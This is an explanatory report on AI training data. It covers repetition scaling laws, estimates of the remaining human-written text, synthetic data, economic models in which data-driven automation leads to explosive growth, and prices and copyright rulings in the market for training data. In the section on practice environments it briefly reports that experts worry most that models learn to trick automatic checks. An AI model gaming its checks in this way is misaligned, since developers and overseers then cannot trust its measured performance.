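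*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* summarises the best-known early result, from 2023, on training models repeatedly on the same text. Up to about four passes were almost as good as fresh text, further passes brought meaningful gains until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at about the fortieth. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured more directly how much less useful repeated text is than fresh text. They trained some models repeatedly on the same text and others once on fresh text, then calculated how much fresh text would have produced the same error as the repeated text.

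Training on a token a second time was worth as much as training on 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell with more passes, especially for models with little training text relative to their size. In one comparison, models of different sizes made four passes over 1 billion tokens. For a model with 59 million parameters, each of the 3 billion repeated tokens was worth 0.81 new ones on average, so the four passes were equivalent to one pass over about 3.4 billion new tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the average value was 0.59, and the four passes were equivalent to one pass over about 2.8 billion new tokens.

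Chai and Xiong also compared repetition with the same amount of training on fresh text. The extra error from repetition was roughly

extra error = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = extra passes × parameters / unique tokens

When a model with 300 million parameters makes five passes over 3 billion unique tokens, the repetition adds about 0.008 bits per byte to its error in predicting text. With only 300 million unique tokens, it adds about 0.09. Differences below 0.002 were too small to measure reliably. Finishing all the passes over one part of the data before starting the next also raised the error, by as much as 0.46 compared with spreading the repeats out.

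More computing power cannot make up for a small dataset indefinitely. With 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts the lowest error for a model with 164 million parameters that makes 5.3 passes over the data. A larger model or more passes would increase the error.

Lovelace and colleagues also found that repetition eventually does harm, because models start to memorise their training text instead of learning general patterns. They advise developers with plenty of computing power to train larger models for fewer passes. To test this advice, they trained the models that three scaling laws recommended for several combinations of data and computing power. Their own law's choice predicted text best every time. With 500 million unique tokens and the largest computing budget, the results were:

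| Recommendation | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 law, which gives later passes less value | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Lovelace and colleagues also reduced the damage from repetition by about 70 percent with a stronger form of weight decay, a technique that discourages large parameter values. The number of useful passes therefore depends on training methods as well as the data. Both teams worked with models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer, so their exact limits may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

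### How much human-written text is left?

The most widely used estimate of the supply of text is from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Will we run out of data?*, which put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for the quality of the text and for training on the same text more than once. Epoch AI gave an 80 percent chance that developers would be using the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

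Most of this text is on the web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Common Crawl as an archive of over 300 billion pages that probably contains more than 100 trillion tokens before filtering. The archive grows by 3 to 5 billion pages, or 1 to 2 percent, a month. Books add little. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports that more than a million volumes scanned at Harvard Library contain about 250 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate.

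Training sets have grown much faster than the archive. Epoch AI's data show that training sets for language models have grown overall by a factor of about 3.7 a year. Growth was slower between Chinchilla, which used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, and Alibaba's Qwen3, which used 36 trillion in April 2025, at a factor of about 2.9 a year. If training sets grew from Qwen3's size at the overall rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026.

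Developers who publish their figures are far from that limit. Motif 3 used 12.5 trillion tokens, and the K2-Horizon models used between 15 and 22 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion for another large open model. All are smaller than Qwen3's training set, and much of the text in two of them is synthetic (written by other models). Companies that keep their training sets secret may use far more, so we cannot tell from the published figures how close the largest developers are to the limit.

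The date also depends on whether developers want to minimise the compute used to train a model or to run it. A small model trained on a lot of text takes more compute to train than a larger model of the same quality, but less to run for millions of users. Epoch AI calculated that if developers trained on five times as much text as makes the best use of training compute, they would use up the stock by 2027.

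The estimate excludes private messages, company files and video. Epoch AI doubted that developers would use private messages on a large scale, because doing so would raise legal problems and competing platforms control the messages.

### Text written by models

Synthetic text has become a major part of training. The K2-Horizon models were trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and nearly 17 percent of their training text consists of problems with the reasoning written out. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion of these are rephrased web text, which gives a model the same facts in new words.

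Good synthetic text can teach known facts very efficiently. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained only on synthetic text that a generator wrote from a limited set of seed documents. They scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than competing models. But the largest of them declined to answer 67 percent of questions about subjects outside the seed documents, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on the web. Declining is better than inventing an answer, but the high rate shows that rewriting the seed documents did not supply knowledge they lacked.

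Training on model output can also make models worse. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) warns of model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and loses more of the rare cases. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a particular disease, and a model that has learned this frequency correctly writes 500 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 61 percent. If none does, a new model trained only on those documents would not learn that the disease exists.

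Developers usually protect against this by basing each synthetic text on a human-written document, which keeps rare cases in the collection if the source documents include them. The K2-Horizon developers still found that variety was their main constraint, because synthetic text at this scale easily falls into a few repetitive patterns. They chose not to check their synthetic pre-training text for correctness, since strict checking would have made it less varied. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think that synthetic data can replace real data only in part, and that unusual cases and new fields still require real data.

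### Practice with automatic checks and feedback from users

For some tasks, a computer can check a model's answer. A developer can give the model a math problem with a known solution, or ask it to write a program that must pass a set of tests. The model tries many times, and training then makes its successful attempts more likely. If it succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, 100 attempts produce about five correct solutions that no person wrote. Unlike rephrasing, this adds information, because the check separates right answers from wrong ones.

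Epoch AI observed in 2024 that AI-generated data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. These are the fields where work is easiest to check automatically. A business strategy or a treatment plan has no comparable test, and it may take years to learn whether it worked. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider the possibility that AI will improve quickly at tasks with clear scores but more slowly at the wider range of work that matters to the economy. Training on automatically checked tasks will reduce the need for human data in those fields, but it will do so elsewhere only if the skills carry over.

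Users' ratings and corrections show which answers people find helpful, information that web pages seldom contain. Developers can use this feedback, along with example answers, in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free or cheap chatbots as an exchange in which users get access partly in return for their conversations.

Post-training can make a useless model useful. In *It's All Training*, a web-trained model with 600 million parameters gave no valid answers until it was post-trained. That result covers post-training as a whole and does not isolate what users contribute. The same model trained on synthetic text followed instructions without separate post-training, so well-chosen synthetic examples can at least partly replace post-training.

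### Progress since the first warnings of a shortage

In 2022, Epoch AI predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that good training data needed a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could beat curated sources, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They also found that models can learn from repeated passes over the same text, which multiplied it by another two to five. Neither change required anyone to write more text, so the supply of usable data depends partly on what developers know how to do with existing text.

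Models continued to improve after 2024. In 2019, the leading language model was GPT-2, which Epoch AI describes as barely coherent. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, AI systems were increasingly useful for discovering better AI algorithms, and the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error had fallen 700-fold. Merali found that each year of progress in models cut the time professionals needed for a task by 8 percent, and attributed 44 percent of the gain to better methods rather than more computing power.

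Researchers still disagree about whether a lack of high-quality data will slow AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite several who expect it to, but also cite Ho and colleagues, who argue that most improvements in algorithms have the same effect as adding data. For example, if a new training method doubles what a model learns from each token, the model learns as much from 300 trillion tokens as it would have from 600 trillion with the old method. The 700-fold gain measures training time, not the amount of text a model needs, so it does not settle the dispute.

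The case for optimism is strongest in mathematics and programming, where models can produce and check their own training data. It is weakest for unpublished knowledge, such as how an experienced engineer diagnoses a faulty turbine. Repeating or rephrasing existing text can't supply that knowledge, so developers have to pay people who have it.

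## What happens to growth when data trains AI to do more of the work?

A company that pays engineers to record how they diagnose a faulty turbine may eventually no longer need them. Farboodi and colleagues published a model of this kind of automation in June 2026. In the model, more data makes machines better at a task, which raises output, which in turn generates more data. With a fixed stock of machines, this loop keeps automating more work, but at an ever slower pace. If society also keeps building machines, growth accelerates without limit.

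### Tasks, machines and data

Producing anything takes many tasks, such as driving, invoicing and cleaning. In the model, either labour or capital (computers and robots) can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Workers are equally productive at every task, but the productivity of machines depends on data about the task:

output per unit of capital in task i = f_i × D_i^φ

D_i is the data collected on the task so far, and f_i measures how easily machines learn the task. The exponent φ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the percentage rise in a machine's productivity from 1 percent more data. Farboodi and colleagues call this exponent η. It differs from the data elasticity because it describes only machines' productivity, not total output. If data on every task grows by 1 percent, total output rises by φ percent times capital's share of income. With φ at 0.2, as in their simulations,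 and a capital share of 30 percent, the data elasticity is 0.06. It would be 0.2 if machines did all the work.

In the model, every unit of a task adds one unit of data about it, whether a person or a machine does the work, and the data never depreciates. All firms can use all the data on a task for free, so nonrivalry has its full effect. If 100 equal firms each kept their data to themselves, each would have a hundredth of the total, and with φ at 0.2 its machines would be about 60 percent less productive.

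### When do machines take over every task?

The answer depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks. It is below 1 if tasks are complements, like cooking and serving in a restaurant, and high if more of one task can easily make up for less of another.

Suppose machines do two tasks and learn both equally easily, but have twice as much data on one. With φ at 0.2, they are 15 percent more productive at that task. The economy then produces 2^(φσ) times as much of it as of the other:

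| σ | Output of the data-rich task relative to the other | Relative gap in data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | Closes |
| 5 | 2 | Stays the same |
| 8 | 3.03 | Widens |

To keep twice as much data on one task as on another, the economy has to keep producing twice as much data on the first task. If σ is below 1/φ, it produces less than twice as much, so the second task catches up. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines then eventually take over practically all tasks. If σ is above 1/φ and some tasks are much easier to learn than others, capital concentrates on the tasks with the most data, and people permanently keep part of the work.

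In the model, complementary tasks always lead to full automation because φ is below 1. The economy cannot do without the tasks that machines are bad at, so people keep doing them, and their work produces the data that machines lack.

### How data on one task helps with another

Data on one task can also be useful for others. Recordings of delivery vans might help a machine learn to drive a forklift, and forklift data might help with a crane. In this version of the model, a task's usable data is a weighted sum of the data on all tasks. If chains of spillovers connect every task to every other, machines eventually take over all tasks, even if σ is high, because data on the tasks that have the most keeps adding to the usable data for the rest.

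This result generously assumes that enough van data can replace crane data. Farboodi and colleagues point out that if a machine needs both kinds, whichever is scarcer can delay automation. Amazon's experience with sales forecasts also suggests that data from related products soon stops improving the forecasts. Farboodi and colleagues cite evidence that training a language model on one classification task helps it with the same kind of task in other subject areas, but has mixed effects on different kinds of task.

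Even strong spillovers may speed up automation only temporarily. In simulations where tasks are complements, stronger spillovers give automation a one-off boost but don't change its later pace. Spillovers that draw on a wider range of tasks make little difference, because the economy already produces balanced amounts of data across tasks.

Spillovers can also delay automation in part of the economy. Farboodi and colleagues divide tasks into a core, such as software, where data from each task greatly helps with the others, and a periphery that learns little from the core. As core machines improve, they can attract capital that might otherwise have automated the periphery. In the model, this happens only if σ is above 1. If core machines become four times as productive and σ is 2, machines in the periphery must be twice as good as before to be worth using. If σ is 0.5, they need to be only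 a quarter as good, because software is now so plentiful that extra capital is worth more elsewhere.

### Why the last tasks take longest

Suppose the stock of capital is fixed and all tasks are equally easy to learn. The share of tasks that people do is then proportional to D^(−φ). With φ at 0.2, halving the share takes 32 times as much data. Output also doubles, which brings in data faster, but each halving still takes about 16 times as long as the one before. If people's share fell to 10 percent after 20 years, it would reach 5 percent only after 320 years. With φ at 0.5, it would reach 5 percent after 40 years.

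Automation can still be quick at first, when it draws on existing data. In one simulation, it slows markedly only after machines have taken over about 95 percent of tasks. Machines could do the remaining tasks too, but people keep doing them because computing power is scarce and more valuable in other uses.

The market also automates more slowly than it should, because producers ignore the value that today's data will have for other firms in the future. If σ is below 1/φ, a planner would first give more capital to tasks with little data, accepting lower output now to make the bottlenecks easier to automate. In a simulation that includes workers, the planner's approach speeds up automation.

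### What happens to wages

Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Cheaper machine output makes the remaining human work more valuable, but workers who lose their tasks compete for the tasks that are left. Farboodi and colleagues prove that when machines eventually take over every task, the two effects cancel out in the long run, so wages may rise for a time but then level off.

The simplest case has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year, and tasks that are all equally easy to automate. Each task contributes equally, so total output equals the amount produced of each task:

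| Share of tasks done by people | Total output | Total wages | Wage per worker | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 5% |

Output rises tenfold, and all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

Wages grow without limit, though more slowly than output, if σ is above 1/φ and people keep some tasks permanently. With σ at 8 and people's share of tasks unchanged, a tenfold rise in output raises wages by only about a third.

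In the model, therefore, when production requires both machines and people, people's work keeps producing data about that work until machines can do it. This reverses a common reason for optimism about wages, the expectation that workers gain most when production requires both.

This result depends on the assumptions that the list of tasks is fixed and that workers can move between tasks without retraining or unemployment. In an extension, new tasks keep appearing, and people have an advantage at first because machines lack the relevant data. How long the advantage lasts depends on how similar the new tasks are to old ones. Trammell and Korinek review what would happen if AI could do essentially all work and conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change. Permanent stagnation is therefore only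 one possible outcome of full automation.

### How growth could become explosive

With a fixed stock of capital, accumulating data keeps raising output forever, but growth slows towards zero. A fully automated economy with a fixed amount of data can grow at a constant rate if it keeps investing, because machines build more machines. Farboodi and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive when data and capital both accumulate.

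Once machines do everything, output is

Y = D^φ × K

where K is capital. Each unit of output adds one unit of data. Suppose society invests 20 percent of output in new capital. When growth is fast enough for wear and tear to be negligible, K is about 0.2 × D, so output is about 0.2 × D^(1 + φ). Doubling the stock of data more than doubles the output that generates new data, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

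In terms of output alone, the loop is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1 + ω)

The left side is the increase in output per year. Dividing by Y gives a growth rate of a × Y^ω, which rises as output rises. Starting from Y₀, the solution is

Y = (Y₀^(−ω) − aωt)^(−1/ω)

The expression in brackets shrinks to zero at time 1/(aωY₀^ω), when output becomes infinite. With a = 0.03 and Y₀ = 1, growth starts at 3 percent a year:

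| ω | First doubling of output | Fourth doubling | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | Never |
| 0.1 | 22 years | 18 years | After about 333 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 7 years | After about 67 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because each takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

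In the data model, ω equals φ/(1 + φ), which is below 0.5 because φ is below 1. With φ at 0.2, ω is about 0.17, and output would become infinite after 200 years. This calculation assumes full automation from the start, which real economies are far from having.

### Why Farboodi's two models disagree

In the model that Farboodi and Veldkamp built, data alone cannot sustain growth, whereas in the automation model it helps to make growth explosive. The models make different assumptions about what data does:

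| | Prediction model | Automation model |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Forecasting a changing target | Teaching machines fixed tasks |
| Ageing | Old data loses value | Data never loses value |
| Best possible result | Forecasts can at best be perfect | Machines can always become more productive |
| Capital | Diminishing returns | Replaces labour, so its returns need not diminish |

The ageing of data does not by itself explain the disagreement. If training data lost 10 percent of its value every year, growth could still explode once the economy generated new data faster than old data lost value. An economy that started with too little data might never reach that point.

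A ceiling on machines' productivity would rule out the explosion. Suppose no amount of data could raise yearly output above 0.4 units per unit of capital, society invested 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wore out each year. Growth in a fully automated economy would then approach 3 percent a year (0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05). It would continue indefinitely without accelerating, because more machines would still produce proportionally more output. Replacing labour therefore sustains growth in this case, even after more data stops raising productivity.

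It is uncertain whether such a ceiling exists. Farboodi and colleagues base their productivity formula on scaling laws. They make the "substantial" assumption that productivity is the inverse of a model's error, perhaps raised to some power, and they leave out the error that no amount of data can remove. If a language model's error is 1.90 and 1.7 of that is irreducible, perfect training would raise the inverse of the error by only 12 percent. Letting the machine work unsupervised could be worth much more, but that gain would also come only once.

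Farboodi and colleagues reply that unlimited productivity isn't essential, because machines also become cheaper to use as capital accumulates. This is a good defence of their claim that automation spreads, but not of the prediction of explosive growth.

### Which feedback loop is strongest?

In this model, output creates two of its own inputs, capital and data. Growth keeps accelerating only if the percentage rises in output from one percent more of each add up to more than 1. With a capital share of 30 percent and a data elasticity of 0.06, the sum is 0.36. In the fully automated economy with φ at 0.2, it is 1.2. Most of the increase comes from capital replacing labour, but data takes the total past 1.

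Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 model of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, includes several feedback loops. In the data loop, better AI raises output, output generates data, and data improves AI. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop's strength by multiplying the percentage effects along it. Merali's experiment with professionals using chatbots implied that one percent more training data raises output per hour by less than 0.06 percent. By that measure, the data loop has less than 6 percent of the strength needed to sustain acceleration alone. Agents that complete whole jobs could make the loop stronger.

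The loop that Cunningham and colleagues consider central runs through research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They estimate the strength of this loop from three figures:

- **Returns to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. To maintain the pace of progress, each tripling of efficiency therefore requires three times as much effort.
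- **Effect on capability.** A tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.
- **Effect on research.** Engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as productively with AI, after a rise of 16 points in the index. That is about 9 percent per point.

At 9 percent a point, 7 points increase research effort by a factor of about 1.9, well short of 3. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at about 15 percent a point. They think the engineers' fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The recent effect could therefore already be close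 to the threshold.

Acceleration might also come in short spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double.

Other researchers put more weight on chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that a feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. None of these loops involves data from production. These probabilities are judgements about whether the loops are strong enough, not how fast they work, and building chip factories takes much longer than changing software.

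Feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth can produce it in combination. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines technological loops between fields of research with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. The result depends on full automation of software research, and Cunningham and colleagues' figures cannot show that this is close.

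The available evidence therefore suggests that data alone would do little to accelerate growth, though it could still be an important constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress attributed to better algorithms comes from better data. Filtering web text gives a gain only once, but AI systems may be able to produce more of the exercises used in later training. There are hardly any public figures on how much AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't measure this part of the loop well.

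### Tasks that hold back the rest

If tasks are complements, automating most of them may add surprisingly little to output. Suppose σ is 0.5, all tasks are equally important and the output of the unautomated tasks stays fixed. Unlimited output of half the tasks would then only double total output. Unlimited output of 90 percent of tasks would raise it tenfold, and of 99 percent a hundredfold, so the largest gains would come from automating the last few tasks.

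In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the remaining tasks "weak links" and use them to explain American growth. They calculate that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. On individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, because the weak links soon limit the gains from better machines for a fixed set of tasks.

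Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up the search for ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy resemble the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of such a link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

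The historical figures are less certain than they look. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks businesses automated in each period, a step they call a "heroic measurement". They describe their numbers as preliminary. The slower scenario also assumes that AI will spread through the economy as earlier machines did, although none of them could do such a wide range of office work.

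*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. The timing of automation matters just as much. According to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blog's author expects at least 30 percent by then, based on the view that automation will come sooner than the scenario allows. The author accepts that bottlenecks matter but assumes they will disappear quickly.

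In Farboodi and colleagues' model, a task that is a weak link eventually stops being one, because the people who do it produce the data that machines lack. This is plausible for driving or stacking shelves, which cameras can record, but much less plausible for choosing a hypothesis, because most of the reasoning leaves no record.

### Physical limits, costly data and slow adoption

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so an equation that predicts infinite output must eventually stop describing the economy. But growth could become very fast before output reaches a physical limit. In the example with ω at 0.5, output after 60 years is 100 times its initial level and growing by 30 percent a year.

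Scarce resources could matter much earlier. Suppose that one percent more land, energy and materials raises output by 0.1 percent, and that their supply is fixed. If doubling capital and these resources together exactly doubles output, one percent more capital alone raises it by 0.9 percent. Data then has to contribute more than 0.1 percent for growth to keep accelerating, so a φ of 0.2 would be enough but 0.06 would not.

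Computing power faces more immediate limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that AI research needs computing power for experiments and data for training, and that slow growth in either could hold back software. Cunningham and colleagues add that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments in computing. They also cite figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

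Data is also more expensive to collect than the basic automation model assumes. Before a machine can do a task at all, it may need a minimum amount of data, which companies have to pay people to create. In Farboodi and colleagues' version of this "cold start", that minimum rises steeply with the task's difficulty. With φ at 0.2, a task twice as hard to start needs 32 times as much data. They expect companies to overcome the problem by paying for enough labelling or recording more at work, and cite a report that Meta planned to capture its employees' mouse movements and keystrokes.

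The loop also depends on businesses using AI productively. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Nine in ten of them said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If data grew in proportion to output, as in the automation model, AI would increase the yearly flow of new data by less than 1 percent over that period.

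## Who earns the returns on data used to train AI?

Training data is hard to price because it is nonrival. Collecting a dataset can cost millions of dollars, but letting one more AI developer use it costs almost nothing. Giving the data away removes the incentive to collect it, while charging enough to cover the collection shuts out some developers who could have used it at almost no extra cost.

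### One dataset and five possible buyers

Suppose a company spends $1 million recording how engineers diagnose faulty turbines. Using the recordings would be worth $800,000 to one AI developer, and $500,000, $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000 to four others. The company charges every buyer the same price:

| Licence | Price | Buyers | Company's profit | Value from using the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
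| Free | $0 | 5 | −$1 million | $2.1 million |
| Non-exclusive, lowest price that covers the cost | $250,000 | 4 | $0 | $1.95 million |
| Non-exclusive, most profitable price | $400,000 | 3 | $200,000 | $1.7 million |
| Exclusive | $1.8 million | 1 | $800,000 | $0.8 million |

The exclusive price is 4.5 times the most profitable non-exclusive price. This multiple is based on Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people about tasks used to train AI models. Two founders of companies that build these tasks independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

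The developer willing to pay the most would pay $1.8 million only if keeping the recordings from its rivals earned it an extra $1 million. Most of that extra $1 million would be profit taken from competitors, so it would add little to the economy's output. The company therefore earns the most from an exclusive licence, although the data produces the least benefit that way. Under that licence, the recordings cost more to make than their use is worth.

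An exclusive licence pays better when the ratio of its price to the non-exclusive price exceeds the number of non-exclusive buyers. According to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article from The Verge, about five companies account for the vast majority of spending on training data. A seller that could supply all five would earn about the same either way, while one whose data interested only two or three would earn more by selling exclusively.

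The company could avoid shutting anyone out by charging each developer what the data is worth to that developer, but it would have to know those amounts, and even the developers may not. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe a "verification paradox", in which buyers cannot judge data without examining it, which gives them a chance to copy it. A developer can instead commission new data and pay for its collection in advance. With public funding, taxpayers cover the cost and everyone can use the result for free, as with the archive of protein shapes.

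### What developers buy

Nobody publishes good statistics on spending. Investors and industry insiders quoted in *Feeding the machine* put it at over $10 billion in 2025. Most contracts are private, but some prices have come out through company filings, interviews and news reports, including Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*:

| Data | Reported price | Source |
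|---|---|---|
| News Corp's archive, licensed to OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Reddit posts, licensed to Google | About $60 million a year | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| HarperCollins non-fiction, licensed to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Freepik's stock images | 2 to 4 cents an image | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
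| A practice task with an automatic check | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A working imitation of a website or app | About $20,000, or $300,000 for a good copy of Slack | Barber and Denain |
| A closed start-up's messages and emails | $10,000 to $100,000 a company | Gizmodo |

News licences increasingly cover uses other than training, such as chatbots' summaries of articles. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, says that training is becoming a smaller part of them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Summaries are easier to price than training because a company can count them. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) reports that Yahoo was the first to sign up to a collective licence that divides payments among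 publishers by how much AI products use their content and whether they credit it.

Large publishers get most of the attention. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes the magazine group as the latest major publisher to sign a multi-year deal with Meta. In *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (AdNews, 2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of a small Australian publisher, warns that others mistake the News Corp deal for the norm when it is an exception. Some publishers are trying to strengthen their bargaining position. The New York Times has joined SPUR, a coalition that seeks common standards for AI licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

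**Paid experts.** Mercor, which supplies expert-made training material, now has annual recurring revenue of $2 billion, according to Lazarus (2026) in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*. That is more than four times the earlier figure of $450 million. The new figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and Dina (2026) notes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that it is gross revenue, before Mercor pays its experts.

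Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91 percent of it from developers of AI models. The company pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so they received roughly $400 million in those six months. These figures come from financial documents seen by The Information, whose reporting 茄子 (2026) relayed in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

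Developers also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, for the automatically checked practice described earlier. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power for each task they train on, more than most tasks cost to buy. A badly designed task can therefore waste more money than developers paid for it, which gives them a reason to pay for quality. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most often that models learn to trick the automatic checks.

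SimpleClosure, a company that helps start-ups shut down, has handled nearly 100 sales of internal messages, documents and code, according to Gizmodo. The money goes to the failed company, although its former employees wrote the messages. SimpleClosure removes personal details before a sale, but Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy still objects that the records concern "identifiable people". Roytburg (2026) reports that Meta collects such data from its own American employees.

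### When copyright lets an owner charge

Owners of published text rely on copyright to make it excludable. American law allows copying without permission if it counts as fair use. Judges consider, among other things, the purpose of the copy and whether it harms the market for the original.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI training. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In a case against Meta, Vince Chhabria found fair use because the authors who sued had not shown that Meta's model harmed the market for their books. He added that such copying would often be illegal if authors could show that harm.

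On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a legal search tool on summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a competing legal database. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, and *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) concludes that the broader question of whether AI training is fair use is still open. For now, copyright owners are in the strongest position when a developer uses their work to build a direct substitute for it.

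Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 books, so the payment per book is

$1.5 billion / 500,000 = $3,000

before lawyers' fees. It looks comparable to HarperCollins's $5,000 a title, but it isn't a market price. It compensates owners for past piracy and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Anthropic also has to delete the pirated files, whereas a buyer normally keeps what it has paid for. Every book earns the same amount, however much or little it taught the model.

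The threat of a much larger penalty also influenced the sum. American courts can award $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies illegally. For 500,000 books, that is $375 million to $75 billion, so the settlement reflects the risks both sides faced at trial.

Legal risk affects ordinary licence prices too. A developer that saw a 10 percent chance of having to pay $3,000 for a book would pay up to $300 to remove the risk, even if the book added nothing to its model. A developer that was certain of winning in court would pay only for what it couldn't otherwise get, such as unpublished material or a live feed. That may be why Anthropic, after years of relying on fair use, made its first payment to a news publisher, the Associated Press, around the November 2026 elections. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) links the payment to election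 night, when old articles are of little use.

Fair use doesn't give anyone a right to see private files. Secrecy therefore protects a company's internal records more reliably than copyright protects a newspaper's website.

### Does private data give lasting market power?

Developers act as though private data matters. They pay extra for exclusive access, and Barber and Denain report that they build more practice environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. After Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI, several other developers mostly stopped using Scale. According to SemiAnalysis, they did not want Meta to see which data they needed most.

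An advantage from private data lasts only if rivals cannot find a substitute, and they often can. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by only months. Much training text, such as the NVIDIA collection used to train Motif 3, is free to every developer. Competitors can also train on a leading model's answers, which pass on some of what the model learned from private data.

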